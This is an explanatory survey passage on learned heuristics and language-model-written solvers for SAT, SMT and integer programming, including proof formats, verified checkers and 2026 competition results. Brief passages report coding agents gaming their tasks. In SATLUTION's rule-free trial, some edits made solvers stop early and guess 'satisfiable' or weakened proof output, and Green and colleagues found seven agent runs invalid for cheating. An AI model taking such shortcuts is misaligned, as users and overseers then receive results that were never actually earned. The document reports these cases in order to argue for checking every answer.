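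NeuroCore raised the number of competition formulas that another solver, Glucose, solved from 186 to 206, but in a control experiment, random numbers worked just as well as the network's scores. Most or all of that gain apparently came from perturbing the search. On 303 hard scheduling problems, however, Glucose solved 20% more with the network's scores than it did alone, while random scores made it solve 2.5% fewer. The network had trained on simpler versions of these problems, so its predictions did carry useful information there.

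Graph-Q-SAT is a branching heuristic trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each decision made before the search ends. In *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic* (2019), Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues used it for the early decisions, when MiniSat's activity scores contain little information because they start at zero, and then returned control to MiniSat. On random formulas, this cut the number of decisions by a factor of two to three. The same model also helped on smaller graph-colouring problems, but on the largest ones the median formula needed about 1.5 times as many decisions as with MiniSat alone.

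*NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the overhead by running its network only once, before the search. The network was trained to predict the values that some variables take in every solution, and the solver tried the predicted value first for each variable. The network took 1.8 seconds on average on an ordinary processor. It could process 308 of the 400 formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition within its memory limit. The solver Kissat solved 203 of those 308 with NeuroBack and 193 without it.

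### From whole-run feedback to comparing single decisions

RLAF, Tönshoff and Grohe's system, also runs its network once. The network gives each variable a positive weight and a preferred value. At every decision, the solver multiplies its own heuristic's score for each variable by that variable's weight, picks the variable with the largest product, and tries its preferred value first, so one network call influences the whole search. In each round of training, the solver runs on each of 100 formulas with 40 different sets of weights, and training shifts the network towards weights that led to fewer decisions.

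On random formulas with 400 variables and three literals per clause, RLAF cut Glucose's average time from 598 to 187 seconds for satisfiable formulas and from 1,896 to 1,113 seconds for unsatisfiable ones. It did not speed up March, a solver that spends more time on each decision, on the unsatisfiable formulas. Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for every combination of solver and problem type.

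ImitSAT, from *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning*, instead copies decisions from recorded solver runs, after removing the detours that the solver later undid.

*SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) trains on direct comparisons between decisions. Sun, Tao and colleagues point out that feedback on a whole run doesn't show which decision helped, and that a recorded decision doesn't show whether another would have been better. They pause the solver CaDiCaL at up to six points in each run and try up to 16 decisions from the same state, usually both values of eight variables. To recreate the state, they restart the solver with the same settings and random seed and run it to the same point. They then change only the next decision and let CaDiCaL continue by itself. The solver can undo this decision like any other guess, so the comparison runs are also sound.

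Three tests compare the results of two decisions:

- A run that finishes within its limit beats one that doesn't.
- If both finish, one decision beats the other if it needed no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts, and fewer of at least one.
- If both finish, the decision that led more directly to the answer wins, for example by needing no further guesses.

SAT-ACT records no preference if the tests disagree or if none of them separates the decisions. About 78% of the pairs from the SR family produced a preference. The network learns to score the preferred decision higher. It also learns from CaDiCaL's own choice, unless an alternative beat it. The extra runs happen only during training. When solving a new formula, the solver can call the network up to three or five times, depending on the setting, and makes every other decision itself.

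Sun and colleagues tested SAT-ACT on SR formulas and on two families, CA and PS, whose generators imitate the structure of industrial problems. They also built the earlier systems into the same version of CaDiCaL. The table gives the change in the total number of conflicts compared with CaDiCaL alone:

| System | SR | CA | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-ACT, up to 5 calls | −42.46% | −20.85% | −43.66% |
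| SAT-ACT, up to 3 calls | −38.01% | −11.05% | −33.23% |
| NeuroCore, up to 5 calls | −38.44% | −6.12% | −22.33% |
| RLAF, 1 call | −26.99% | −23.42% | −20.12% |
| Graph-Q-SAT, up to 5 calls | −24.36% | −6.68% | −3.90% |
| ImitSAT, up to 5 calls | −0.35% | +1.50% | −1.75% |

SAT-ACT has the best result on two of the three families, although on SR the much older NeuroCore comes within about four percentage points. These savings in conflicts do not mean that SAT-ACT solved the formulas faster. The formulas have at most 200 variables, and CaDiCaL often solves them in milliseconds, while five calls to the network took between 69 and 101 milliseconds on average. Sun and colleagues therefore present the results as savings in search effort, not running time.

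### Results on competition formulas

For a harder test, Sun and colleagues trained a separate model on formulas from the 2017–2022 SAT Competitions. They then ran CaDiCaL with and without it on the 400 main-track formulas from each of the next three years. They allowed three calls and 5,000 seconds per formula:

| Year | CaDiCaL: solved (satisfiable + unsatisfiable) | With SAT-ACT: solved (satisfiable + unsatisfiable) |
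|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 251 (116 + 135) | 251 (115 + 136) |
| 2024 | 264 (137 + 127) | 266 (135 + 131) |
| 2025 | 253 (144 + 109) | 256 (143 + 113) |

Over the three years, the guided solver solved five more of the 1,200 formulas than the unguided solver, with nine more unsatisfiable ones and four fewer satisfiable ones. These differences are too small to show a real advantage. The guided solver solved 21 formulas that the unguided one missed, and missed 16 that the unguided one solved. If a coin toss had decided which solver solved each of those 37 formulas, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The small loss on satisfiable formulas is equally weak evidence that the guided solver is worse on them, especially as SAT-ACT saved more conflicts on satisfiable SR formulas than on unsatisfiable ones.

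The running times are better evidence that the guidance helps. Both versions solved 752 of the same formulas, and the guided one was faster on 448 of these and took 10.15% less time in total, including network calls. The two versions gave the same answer on all 752, as they should if guidance affects only the search order. But the time-sharing bound in the previous section implies that a 10% saving is too small to justify running the guided solver alongside the default one.

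Sun and colleagues did not measure the 10% gain against CaDiCaL's default settings. In both versions, they turned off the solver's light preprocessing and restricted it to one of its two search modes. They also compared SAT-ACT only with unguided CaDiCaL on these formulas. Given NeuroCore's results with random scores, a run with a few random decisions in place of the network's would show how much of the gain comes from what the network learned.

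### Why the savings shrink

The time spent on network calls explains only part of the difference between the generated families and the competition. Calls on competition formulas took 8 to 10 seconds on average. Selsam and Bjørner roughly estimate that a solver handles 10,000 conflicts per second, so it could work through at least 80,000 during one call. On the formulas that both versions solved, the guided solver spent an average of 13% of its time waiting for the network. But three calls use only about half a minute of a 5,000-second limit, so faster calls alone would probably not let the guided solver solve many more formulas.

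Formula size matters more, because a few good decisions have less influence on a long search. Sun and colleagues applied their trained models, with three calls, to larger formulas from the same three generators. The reduction in conflicts fell from 38% to 28% on SR, from 11% to 4% on CA and from 33% to 4% on PS. The median PS formula still needed less than half as many propagations as with CaDiCaL alone, but the hardest formulas, which account for most of the total effort, benefited far less.

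Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, found a similar pattern when they used a network once, to set the initial variable order. In CaDiCaL, their best versions cut propagations by 10–20% on the easier formulas of a mixed, mostly generated benchmark. They saw no clear gain on formulas that needed more than about 100,000 propagations, or on the 2024 competition formulas. They suspect that the solver's own activity scores soon overwrite the network's order. But reimposing the order at every restart did not help, and it made MiniSat slower on larger formulas. They suggest that this interfered with the scores the solver needs to explore the problem properly. They also think that good orders are harder to predict for large formulas.

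Some formulas are too large for the network to process. SAT-ACT does not call the network if twice the number of variables, plus the number of clauses, plus the total length of the clauses exceeds two million. NeuroBack's memory limit excluded 92 of the 400 competition formulas.

Competition formulas also differ from the training data much more than generated test formulas do. When the same generator produces the training and test formulas, a network can learn regularities that hold in both. The 2018 competition included problems about mining Bitcoins, allocating students to time slots and verifying floating-point arithmetic, and new kinds of problem appear each year. Selsam and Bjørner argue that many users are better placed, because they solve a long series of problems from one source and can train a network for it. The 20% gain on scheduling problems supports this, but the problems are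 not public, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

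## Checkable proofs of SAT answers, and solvers written by language models

A branching network can at worst slow a solver down, because it doesn't change the solver's code. Language models have since begun to rewrite that code, which gives them many more ways to speed up the solver but also lets them introduce bugs that make its answers wrong. For example, if an edit to the conflict analysis drops one literal from a learned clause, the clause may no longer follow from the formula, and the solver can then report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. The invariant argument for choice points doesn't rule out such errors, because it assumes that the solver takes only legal steps.

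A model that changes only a solver's settings poses less risk than one that writes the solver's code. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let agents propose options for the SMT solver cvc5, while a fixed program measured each proposal and validated the solutions cvc5 returned. On problems the agents had not trained on, the tuned settings produced more validated solutions than the official settings in ten of the 13 divisions of a 2026 competition set. Changing options could not introduce a bug into cvc5, though an unusual combination might expose an existing one.

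When a model rewrites the code, the user needs a certificate for every answer, which for "unsatisfiable" means a proof.

### Logging a proof and checking it

With proof logging, the solver writes each clause it learns to a file, in order. The last entry is the empty clause, which has no alternatives and is therefore always false. The checker reads the original formula from its own copy and then tests the logged clauses one at a time, by a method called reverse unit propagation (RUP):

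1. Assume that every literal in the new clause is false.
2. Propagate: wherever a clause has only one literal left that is not false, make that literal true.
3. If some clause becomes false, accept the new clause and add it to the list. Otherwise reject the proof.

The test is valid because assuming the new clause is false leads to a contradiction, so at least one of its literals must be true whenever the earlier clauses are all true. Clauses that a CDCL solver learns pass the test by design. The solver derives them by combining clauses that forced values during the search, and assuming the new clause is false makes those same clauses force values again until they reach the same conflict.

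Here is the four-clause formula from the previous section, with its clauses numbered:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or z
4. not x or not z

A solver that first guesses "x is true" learns "not x" and then finds that the formula is unsatisfiable. Its proof has two lines:

5. not x
6. (the empty clause)

To test line 5, the checker assumes x is true. Clause 3 then forces z to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so the checker accepts the line. Line 6 has no literals, so the checker assumes nothing. Clause 5 makes x false, and clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The checker therefore accepts the empty clause, which completes the proof, and the file contains none of the solver's guesses.

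Earlier solvers had to write out every resolution step. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), RUP simplified this by letting the solver list only the clauses and leaving the checker to reconstruct the reasons.

### Steps that do not follow from the formula

RUP can't justify everything that modern solvers do, because some useful clauses don't follow from the formula. Suppose a solver introduces a new variable, a, as shorthand for "x and y". It needs three clauses: "not a or x", "not a or y" and "a or not x or not y". None of them follows from a formula in which a does not occur. But adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, since we can extend any solution by setting a to the value of "x and y".

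A second kind of step, called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology), allows such additions. Let C be the new clause and l one of its literals. The checker finds every clause D that contains the opposite literal, "not l". For each D, it joins C to the rest of D and tests the joined clause by RUP. It accepts C if every joined clause passes or if no clause contains "not l".

To see why this is safe, suppose an assignment satisfies all the current clauses but makes C false. Then l is false, and switching it to true makes C true. Only clauses that contain "not l" could become false after the switch. For each such clause D, the joined clause follows from the current clauses, so it was true before the switch. Since C was false, the true literal must have been in the rest of D, and the switch doesn't change that literal. Every D therefore stays true, and the new assignment satisfies C and all the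 other clauses.

The first two shorthand clauses pass with "not a" as l, because no clause contains a yet. For the third, l is a, and joining the third clause to the rest of "not a or x" gives a clause with both x and "not x", which is always true. The same happens with "not a or y", which gives both y and "not y".

A checker that accepts RAT steps has a weaker invariant than a solver that adds only implied clauses. Its invariant is that if the original formula has a solution, so does the current list of clauses. RUP steps, RAT steps and deletions all preserve this invariant. If the list contains the empty clause, it has no solution, so neither does the original formula.

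### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

The DRAT format combines these steps with deletions. A DRAT file lists the clauses that the solver added, each of which must pass RUP or RAT, and the clauses that it deleted, so that the checker can drop them too. With x, y and z written as 1, 2 and 3, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 at the end of each clause, the proof above becomes

```
-1 0
0
```

This is easy for a solver to write, but the checker has to search for the clauses that force values. The LRAT format removes the search by giving each clause a number and adding hints:

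```
5 -1 0 3 4 0
6 0 5 1 2 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, "not x", with the hint that clause 3 forces a value and clause 4 then becomes false. The second line adds the empty clause, with clauses 5, 1 and 2 as its hints. The checker only has to follow the hints, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct in a proof assistant.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, divides the work between two programs. A fast, unverified program reads the solver's DRAT file, finds the hints and writes an LRAT file. A formally verified checker then tests that file against the original formula. If a bug in the first program produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it. The first program may even turn an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof, which is harmless because only the LRAT proof needs to be correct.

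Newer solvers can write the hints themselves. *Happy Ending* (2024) uses a SAT solver to prove that every set of 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, contains an empty hexagon. The solver, CaDiCaL, sent its LRAT proof straight to the verified checker cakeLPR, which checked it while CaDiCaL was still running. This added little time and avoided storing very large files.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes two LRAT checkers for which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. The theorem for the faster one is that if it accepts, the bytes of the input file encode a formula that has no solution. The user still has to trust the verification tool, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and a few lines that print the verdict. When testers deliberately swapped the program's two exits in an early version, it still passed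 verification, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The agents then changed the program so that it can reach the line that prints "verified" only where the proof has established the claim.

Philipp's verified checker is as fast as the fastest unverified LRAT checker on one processor thread and faster on eight, so verification need not make a checker slow. Philipp also reports finding soundness defects in three existing proof checkers. One was drat-trim, a standard checker for DRAT proofs, so a user who relies on drat-trim alone is trusting a program that has accepted proofs it should have rejected.

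### Language models that rewrite an existing solver

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built at NVIDIA that lets language models edit the whole solver. It started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned a change and another edited the code, which ran to tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. A cluster of 800 processors then ran the new version on that competition's 400 formulas in about an hour, and the results guided the next plan.

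A new version had to pass a two-stage gate before its speed counted:

1. It had to compile and then handle 115 very easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer.
2. It had to solve harder formulas with known answers. A separate program substituted each claimed solution into its formula, and an external DRAT checker tested the proof for each "unsatisfiable".

Over the whole run, 11 versions crashed on some formulas because of memory errors, 4 failed functional or proof validation, and 9 became much slower. The system dropped them all automatically. According to Yu and colleagues, no version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas.

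The agents also worked under written rules that required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and banned both tricks for particular formulas and stopping the search because of a prediction. In a preliminary experiment without the rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and another eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver stop early and predict that the formula was satisfiable. Others accidentally weakened the code that produces proofs. With the rules, at most 15 of some 70 versions crashed or failed validation, which is a lower rate, though 20 cycles are too few to measure the difference precisely. The rules mainly prevented wasted cycles. The checks would have caught a predicted "satisfiable" anyway, because a prediction comes with no assignment to substitute into the formula.

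Yu and colleagues then ran the best versions on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which had played no part in the evolution:

| Solver | Formulas solved within 5,000 seconds |
|---|---|
| Three best SATLUTION solvers | 347, 345, 344 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, competition winner | 334 |
| kissat-public, second place | 331 |

The two competition entries solved 327 and 321 formulas in the official results, so Yu and colleagues' machines were somewhat faster, but every solver in the table ran on the same machines. A gain of 13 formulas is large compared with what the branching networks achieved on competition formulas. It is less clearly an improvement on human work than Yu and colleagues suggest. They call the 2025 winners human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists AE-Kissat-MAB among the solvers that language models had helped to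 optimise.

It is hard to tell which of SATLUTION's changes produced the gain. The agents added more than 10,000 lines, and Yu and colleagues found the new parts too entangled to test one by one. Entangled code is also hard to review for errors, so trusting such a solver depends on checking its output.

AutoModSAT gives the model much less freedom. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* describes a MiniSat-based solver that people first reorganised so that seven functions contain the heuristics, such as when to restart and how to raise a variable's activity score. The language model, DeepSeek-V3, may rewrite only these functions. All seven concern choice points, but they are C++ functions with access to the solver's data. For example, one new restart function also deletes learned clauses after every sixteenth restart. It keeps its running averages in variables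 shared by all copies of the solver in one process, which is harmless with one copy but could cause trouble in a parallel solver.

The restriction still allowed large gains on some kinds of problem. On 20 formulas about assigning a processor's registers to a program's variables, AutoModSAT's version solved 18, while the solver it started from solved about six and Kissat solved four. Kissat with tuned settings did far better than AutoModSAT's version on a family of number puzzles, mostly because those settings switched off preprocessing, which none of the seven functions controls. AutoModSAT checks "unsatisfiable" answers with drat-trim, so adding a verified LRAT checker would make its check stronger.

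### Solvers written from scratch

Green and colleagues removed the old solver altogether. They took 189 families of formulas from two decades of competitions and asked a coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to write a new solver for each family. The agent ran separately for each of three proof formats. It saw the results on 80% of a family's formulas, and they measured the solver's speed on the rest. A solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to build.

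Many of these programs hardly search. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because they require more rooks than the rows can hold. Such a program would work badly as a general solver, and no one would want to prove it correct for all formulas, but that isn't necessary when a checker verifies the proofs it produces.

For each family, Green and colleagues compared the new solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. They used the competition's usual score, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted at twice the time limit. The new solvers' scores were 12 times better on average, or five times better when both sides' scores included proof-checking time. In one family, including that time turned a 917-fold advantage into a disadvantage, because the solver had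 found proofs that were quick to write but very slow to check. Green and colleagues also checked the agents' transcripts for cheating and repeated the seven runs they found to be invalid.

*LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) applies the same approach to a problem that is harder to certify. The coding agent Claude Code wrote an entire SMT solver, except for the existing SAT solver CaDiCaL inside it. The solver handles equations between objects and functions about which nothing else is known. For example, from "a = b" it can conclude that f(a) = f(b).

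The first version did not support "and" and "or", although the agent had described SMT solving correctly. Later versions sometimes reported "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable formulas. In one case, the SAT solver could treat the values "true" and "false" as the same object, which produced a false contradiction. The agent repaired such bugs well once it had a failing example. To find more examples, Janota and Olšák had it write a program that generated random formulas and compared the new solver's answers with those of an established one.

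The finished program solved 7,468 formulas from a standard collection, while two leading SMT solvers, z3 and cvc5, solved 7,500 and 7,494. This is a strong result for an agent working from short instructions, though it covers only one of the simplest theories that SMT solvers support.

### The 2026 SAT Competition

Solvers written or tuned by AI had their own categories at the 2026 SAT Competition. They followed the same rules as the other entries but could not win the regular prizes (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). In the Main track, every answer needs a certificate. Proofs have been compulsory since 2013, which made the results much more trustworthy, according to a talk by Biere (2024), the developer of CaDiCaL. Teams choose among several proof formats, each with a verified checker (SAT Competition, *Output Format*). One wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver (SAT Competition,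 *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*).

The Karlsruhe research group SAtRes reported in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that satsuma-iter+kissat won the Main track overall, solving 276 formulas. Green and colleagues write that a general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won the competition's "SAT track". Given the rule about prizes, they presumably mean one of the AI categories.

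A team led by Huawei won the award for satisfiable formulas in the AI category of the Parallel track, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). To win it, an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best solver without AI. The Parallel track requires solvers to give a solution with each "satisfiable" answer but doesn't require a proof with an "unsatisfiable" one.

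SAtRes also entered two versions of its parallel solver, Mallob. The fast version won the Parallel track. The other checked its proofs while it ran and performed much worse. This may be partly because it used CaDiCaL internally, while the fast version used Kissat.

When a competition does not require proofs, its organisers can do little to check an answer that a problem is unsatisfiable. The 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which work with linear inequalities over true/false variables, had a category that did not require proofs. Its results page, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), warns that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable", because the only check is whether another solver found a solution.

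### Testing a solver and checking each answer

Yu and colleagues describe SATLUTION as working "under strict correctness guarantees". The gate guarantees that a solver's answers on the test formulas are correct if a sound checker accepted their proofs. But the solver may have a bug that none of the tests triggered, so each new answer needs its own proof.

A simple calculation shows how little a clean test record proves by itself. Suppose a solver answers 347 formulas correctly, and suppose these are a random sample of everything its users will ask. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is

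(1 − p)^347,

which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.86%. The record is therefore compatible with one wrong answer in every 116, or 8,600 in a million. Real tests are weaker than this, because users bring formulas unlike the test set. A proof of the individual answer avoids these problems, since its force does not depend on the solver's record.

Green and colleagues ran the best solver for each family on the formulas of every other family. Most of the solvers detected that the formulas were foreign and returned "unknown". But in seven pairings of a solver with a foreign family, the checker rejected results. Each of these solvers had been chosen as the best for its own family, yet without the checker a user would have received unsupported results.

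Many users run solvers without checking proofs. When Green and colleagues fitted their solvers into five real systems for tasks such as checking circuits and software, they found that such systems often accept the solver's answers with proof logging switched off. This was a reasonable risk with a solver that thousands of people had used for years, but it is much less reasonable with one that an agent has just written, even if it passed every test. A user who can't check every proof can still use the older solver for the answers that matter most.

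In SMT, the proof is often the obstacle, because it must cover the theory's laws and the solver's preprocessing as well as the true/false reasoning. Janota and Olšák asked their agent to make the solver export a Lean proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer. Lean accepted 285 of them. The other 3,884 attempts failed, mostly because Lean's automation could not complete a step or ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs among the failures, and most of the answers are probably right, since the solver had passed extensive comparison with established solvers. But users have only that comparison to rely on for more than nine in ten of the "unsatisfiable" answers.

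Even the 285 depend on the untrusted solver as well as Lean, because the solver writes the formula's assumptions into the exported file as axioms. If it mistranslates an assumption, Lean can correctly check a proof about the wrong formula. Philipp found a fault of this kind in another SMT solver, whose valid proofs refuted a problem other than its input. Having the checker read the original problem itself, as SAT proof checkers do, fixes this. Philipp extended z3 to write certificates for its theory reasoning. His checkers then certified all 3,726 queries that z3 had answered while verifying 20 software packages, including the checkers' own code.

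## Learned branching, diving and cut selection in integer programming

SAT and SMT solvers answer yes-or-no questions, but many practical problems require finding the best option. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a solver maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Airlines use MILP to schedule their crews. Anyone can check that a proposed solution meets the constraints, but to show that no better one exists, the solver has to account for every other possibility. A learned heuristic can make the claim of optimality wrong, and checking the solution against the constraints would not reveal the error.

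### Branch and bound

This problem is small enough to solve by hand:

maximise 5x + 4y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with x and y non-negative whole numbers.

The solver first allows x and y to be fractions. This gives the linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve and has a best value of 21, at x = 3 and y = 1.5. The relaxation permits every whole-number solution, so none of them can have a value above 21. A sceptic can check this bound by adding three quarters of the first constraint to half of the second, which gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21.

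Because y can't be 1.5, the solver branches by splitting the problem into y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2, which loses no whole-number solution. It then solves the relaxation of each part, called a node, and splits again where a variable is still fractional.

| Node | Best point of the relaxation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | (3, 1.5) | 21 |
| y ≥ 2 | (2, 2) | 18 |
| y ≤ 1 | (3⅓, 1) | 20⅔ |
| y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 3 | (3, 1) | 19 |
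| y ≤ 1 and x ≥ 4 | (4, 0) | 20 |

The incumbent is the best whole-number solution found so far. The dual bound is the highest value that the search has not yet ruled out, and the optimality gap is the dual bound minus the incumbent's value. The solver may discard a node once its bound is no higher than the incumbent's value. This method is called branch and bound.

The solver returns 20 whether it starts with y ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. If it starts with y ≥ 2, its first incumbent is (2, 2), worth 18. Solving the relaxation for y ≤ 1 then lowers the dual bound to 20⅔, which leaves a gap of 2⅔, or about 15% of the incumbent's value. The solver splits the y ≤ 1 node, finds solutions worth 19 and then 20, and has no nodes left to search. If it starts with y ≤ 1 and reaches (4, 0) first, it discards the other two nodes because their bounds, 19 and 18, are below 20.

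This follows from the invariant argument for choice points. Here the invariant is that every solution better than the incumbent lies in a node that is still open. Splitting a node preserves it, and so does discarding one on a proven bound. A model may therefore choose both the node and the variable. (Real solvers compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, and the next section deals with the rounding errors.)

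Suppose instead that a model predicts the bounds. The solver has found a solution with value 18, and the model wrongly predicts that no solution with y ≤ 1 exceeds 17. The solver discards that node and returns 18 with a gap of zero. Checking the constraints doesn't reveal the error, because (2, 2) satisfies all of them. The model could safely have predicted multipliers for the constraints instead, as with the number u in the earlier example of a bound. For example, adding five sixths of the first constraint to two thirds of "y ≤ 1" proves that 5x + 4y ≤ 20⅔. Other non-negative multipliers also prove a bound, provided that the combined left-hand side has coefficients of at least 5 on x and 4 on y.

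A model might also fix y = 1 because it predicts that value in the best solution. The solver then returns (3, 1), with value 19. This solution is feasible and better than 18, but it is the best only among solutions with y = 1.

### Strong branching and its imitation

In the example, each node has at most one fractional variable. Real problems often have hundreds, and the choice among them largely determines the size of the search. Strong branching tries out every candidate. It solves the relaxations of both resulting nodes and multiplies the two drops in the bound. At the start of the example, the score of y is

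(21 − 20⅔) × (21 − 18) = ⅓ × 3 = 1.

The solver branches on the candidate with the highest score. This usually keeps the search tree small, but it requires solving two extra relaxations per candidate. Solvers therefore also use pseudocosts, which estimate the drops using data from earlier branchings on the same variable. SCIP, the open-source solver in all the branching experiments below, uses strong branching by default only until a variable's pseudocosts become reliable.

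A model can be trained to predict strong branching's choice with less computation. Khalil and colleagues did this in 2016 by training a ranking model early in each run and using it for the rest, according to *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026). In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a graph network in advance, using 100,000 recorded decisions for each of four families of generated problems. The network resembles the graph networks for SAT, with constraints in place of clauses.

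In set covering, the goal is to choose sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. On these problems, the network picked the same variable as strong branching 65.5% of the time. With a one-hour limit, it solved the largest of them in 70 of 100 runs, compared with 65 for SCIP's default rule, and needed about 30,000 nodes instead of 47,000. In independent-set problems, the goal is to choose as many points of a graph as possible with no two joined by a line. On the largest of these, the network solved 29 runs, compared with 42 for the default rule.

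A model that closely imitates strong branching can still produce a very large search tree. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) construct problems on which a model's scores differ arbitrarily little from strong branching's, yet strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes and the model needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 20, that is at most 41 nodes against more than two million. *Learning to Branch* (2018) had already proved a similar result for a weighted mix of two scoring rules. On some problems, a small change in the weight turns a tree of constant size into an exponential one. These are worst cases, and Cheng and Basu stress that they don't contradict good results on particular families of problems.

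Experiments also provide evidence against imitating strong branching as a goal. *LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to write short scoring programs and kept those that led to small search trees. Its program for independent-set problems agreed with strong branching only 25% of the time, against 49% for a graph network, but was faster at every problem size. Rewarding agreement with strong branching instead raised agreement to 39%, but also raised the average time on small problems from 11 to 45 seconds.

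### Results on generated problems

Most studies still use the four families from Gasse and colleagues' paper. Besides set covering and independent set, these are combinatorial auctions, in which bidders want bundles of items, and facility location, in which a planner decides which sites to open. Bayramoğlu and colleagues replaced the graph network with a simple formula that has less than 4% as many parameters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-B&B*, had a language model write rules for choosing both variables and nodes. All the results in this table come from the largest problems in each study, with a limit of one hour:

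| Learned rule | Problems | SCIP version | Learned rule: solved, average time, nodes | SCIP's default: solved, average time, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 80 independent set | 8.0.0 | 39; 1,512 s; 68,607 | 27; 2,344 s; 65,811 |
| Hou and colleagues | 80 auctions | 8.0.0 | 79; 245 s; 26,901 | 80; 222 s; 17,125 |
| Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 100 set-covering runs | 8.0.0 | 69; 1,196 s; 74,019 | 65; 1,281 s; 89,785 |
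| Chen and colleagues | 80 facility location | 10.0.1 | 80; 419 s; 721 | 78; 1,188 s; 248 |
| Chen and colleagues | 80 auctions | 10.0.1 | 73; 1,011 s; 59,289 | 80; 293 s; 32,774 |

Chen and colleagues' rules were the fastest of the methods they tested in six of 12 combinations of problem family and size. However, their auction rules, which the language model had developed on ten small auctions, lost their advantage on larger ones. They took less than half the default's time on new small auctions, but more than three times as long as the default on the largest ones.

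On facility location, Chen and colleagues' rules processed nearly three times as many nodes as the default rule in about a third of the time. The default rule spends much of its time on trial relaxations, which don't count as nodes. Bayramoğlu and colleagues warn that its node count understates its search effort, so they avoid comparing it with the node counts of learned rules.

A model's running time also matters, as in SAT solving. Bayramoğlu and colleagues ran the same graph network with and without a graphics processor. The network makes the same choices either way, but on large set-covering problems it solved 63 runs with the processor and 19 without it.

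*Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chooses both variables and nodes using a record of the whole search so far. With SCIP 7.0.3 and a one-hour limit, it processed fewer nodes than every practical competitor on all four problem families. On larger independent-set problems, it needed 1,180 nodes and 412 seconds, while the next-best method needed 6,086 nodes and 460 seconds. On larger set-covering problems, it needed the fewest nodes, 403, but took 37 seconds, while a plain pseudocost rule needed 667 nodes and took 26 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test SCIP's default branching rule, so their results don't show whether a user should switch from it.

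### Results on real problems

A learned rule can beat SCIP's default just by skipping strong branching. Butkeraites (2026) tested for this in *Can a Language Model Write the Weights?*, where the language model Claude wrote the weights of small scoring networks directly, without training (it also wrote the paper). On 32 bus-driver scheduling problems based on the timetable of Atlanta's transit agency, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, one network took 57 seconds on average and SCIP's default rule took 89. But SCIP's built-in pseudocost rule, which never uses strong branching, also took 57 seconds, so the network added nothing beyond the time saved by skipping strong branching. Any study that reports a gain over the default should include a comparison with the pseudocost rule, just as studies of SAT branching should include a comparison with random scores.

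Quick branching decisions do not explain every gain. On generated independent-set problems, Butkeraites's network took 0.37 times as long as the default, while the pseudocost rule took about twice as long. So Hou and colleagues' large gain on the same family is probably real too.

MIPLIB, a public library of problems from many applications, is a harder test because its problems have little in common. Butkeraites ran the network trained on the generated problems on 39 MIPLIB problems, using SCIP 10.0 with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. SCIP solved 19 with the network and 24 with the default. On the 17 non-trivial problems solved both ways, it averaged 5,080 nodes with the network and 1,989 with the default.

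In *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization*, Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2025) trained a model on 25 varied problems from MIPLIB and a similar library. They tested it with SCIP 6.0.1 and a one-hour time limit. The model searched fewer nodes than earlier learned rules on about three quarters of the easier test problems, but fewer than SCIP's default rule on only 18%. They gave the solver the optimal value in advance and switched off its heuristics for finding solutions, which isolates the effect of branching but makes the test less like ordinary use. The survey *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) had found that the kind of rule SCIP uses by default outperformed learned rules designed for collections of varied problems.

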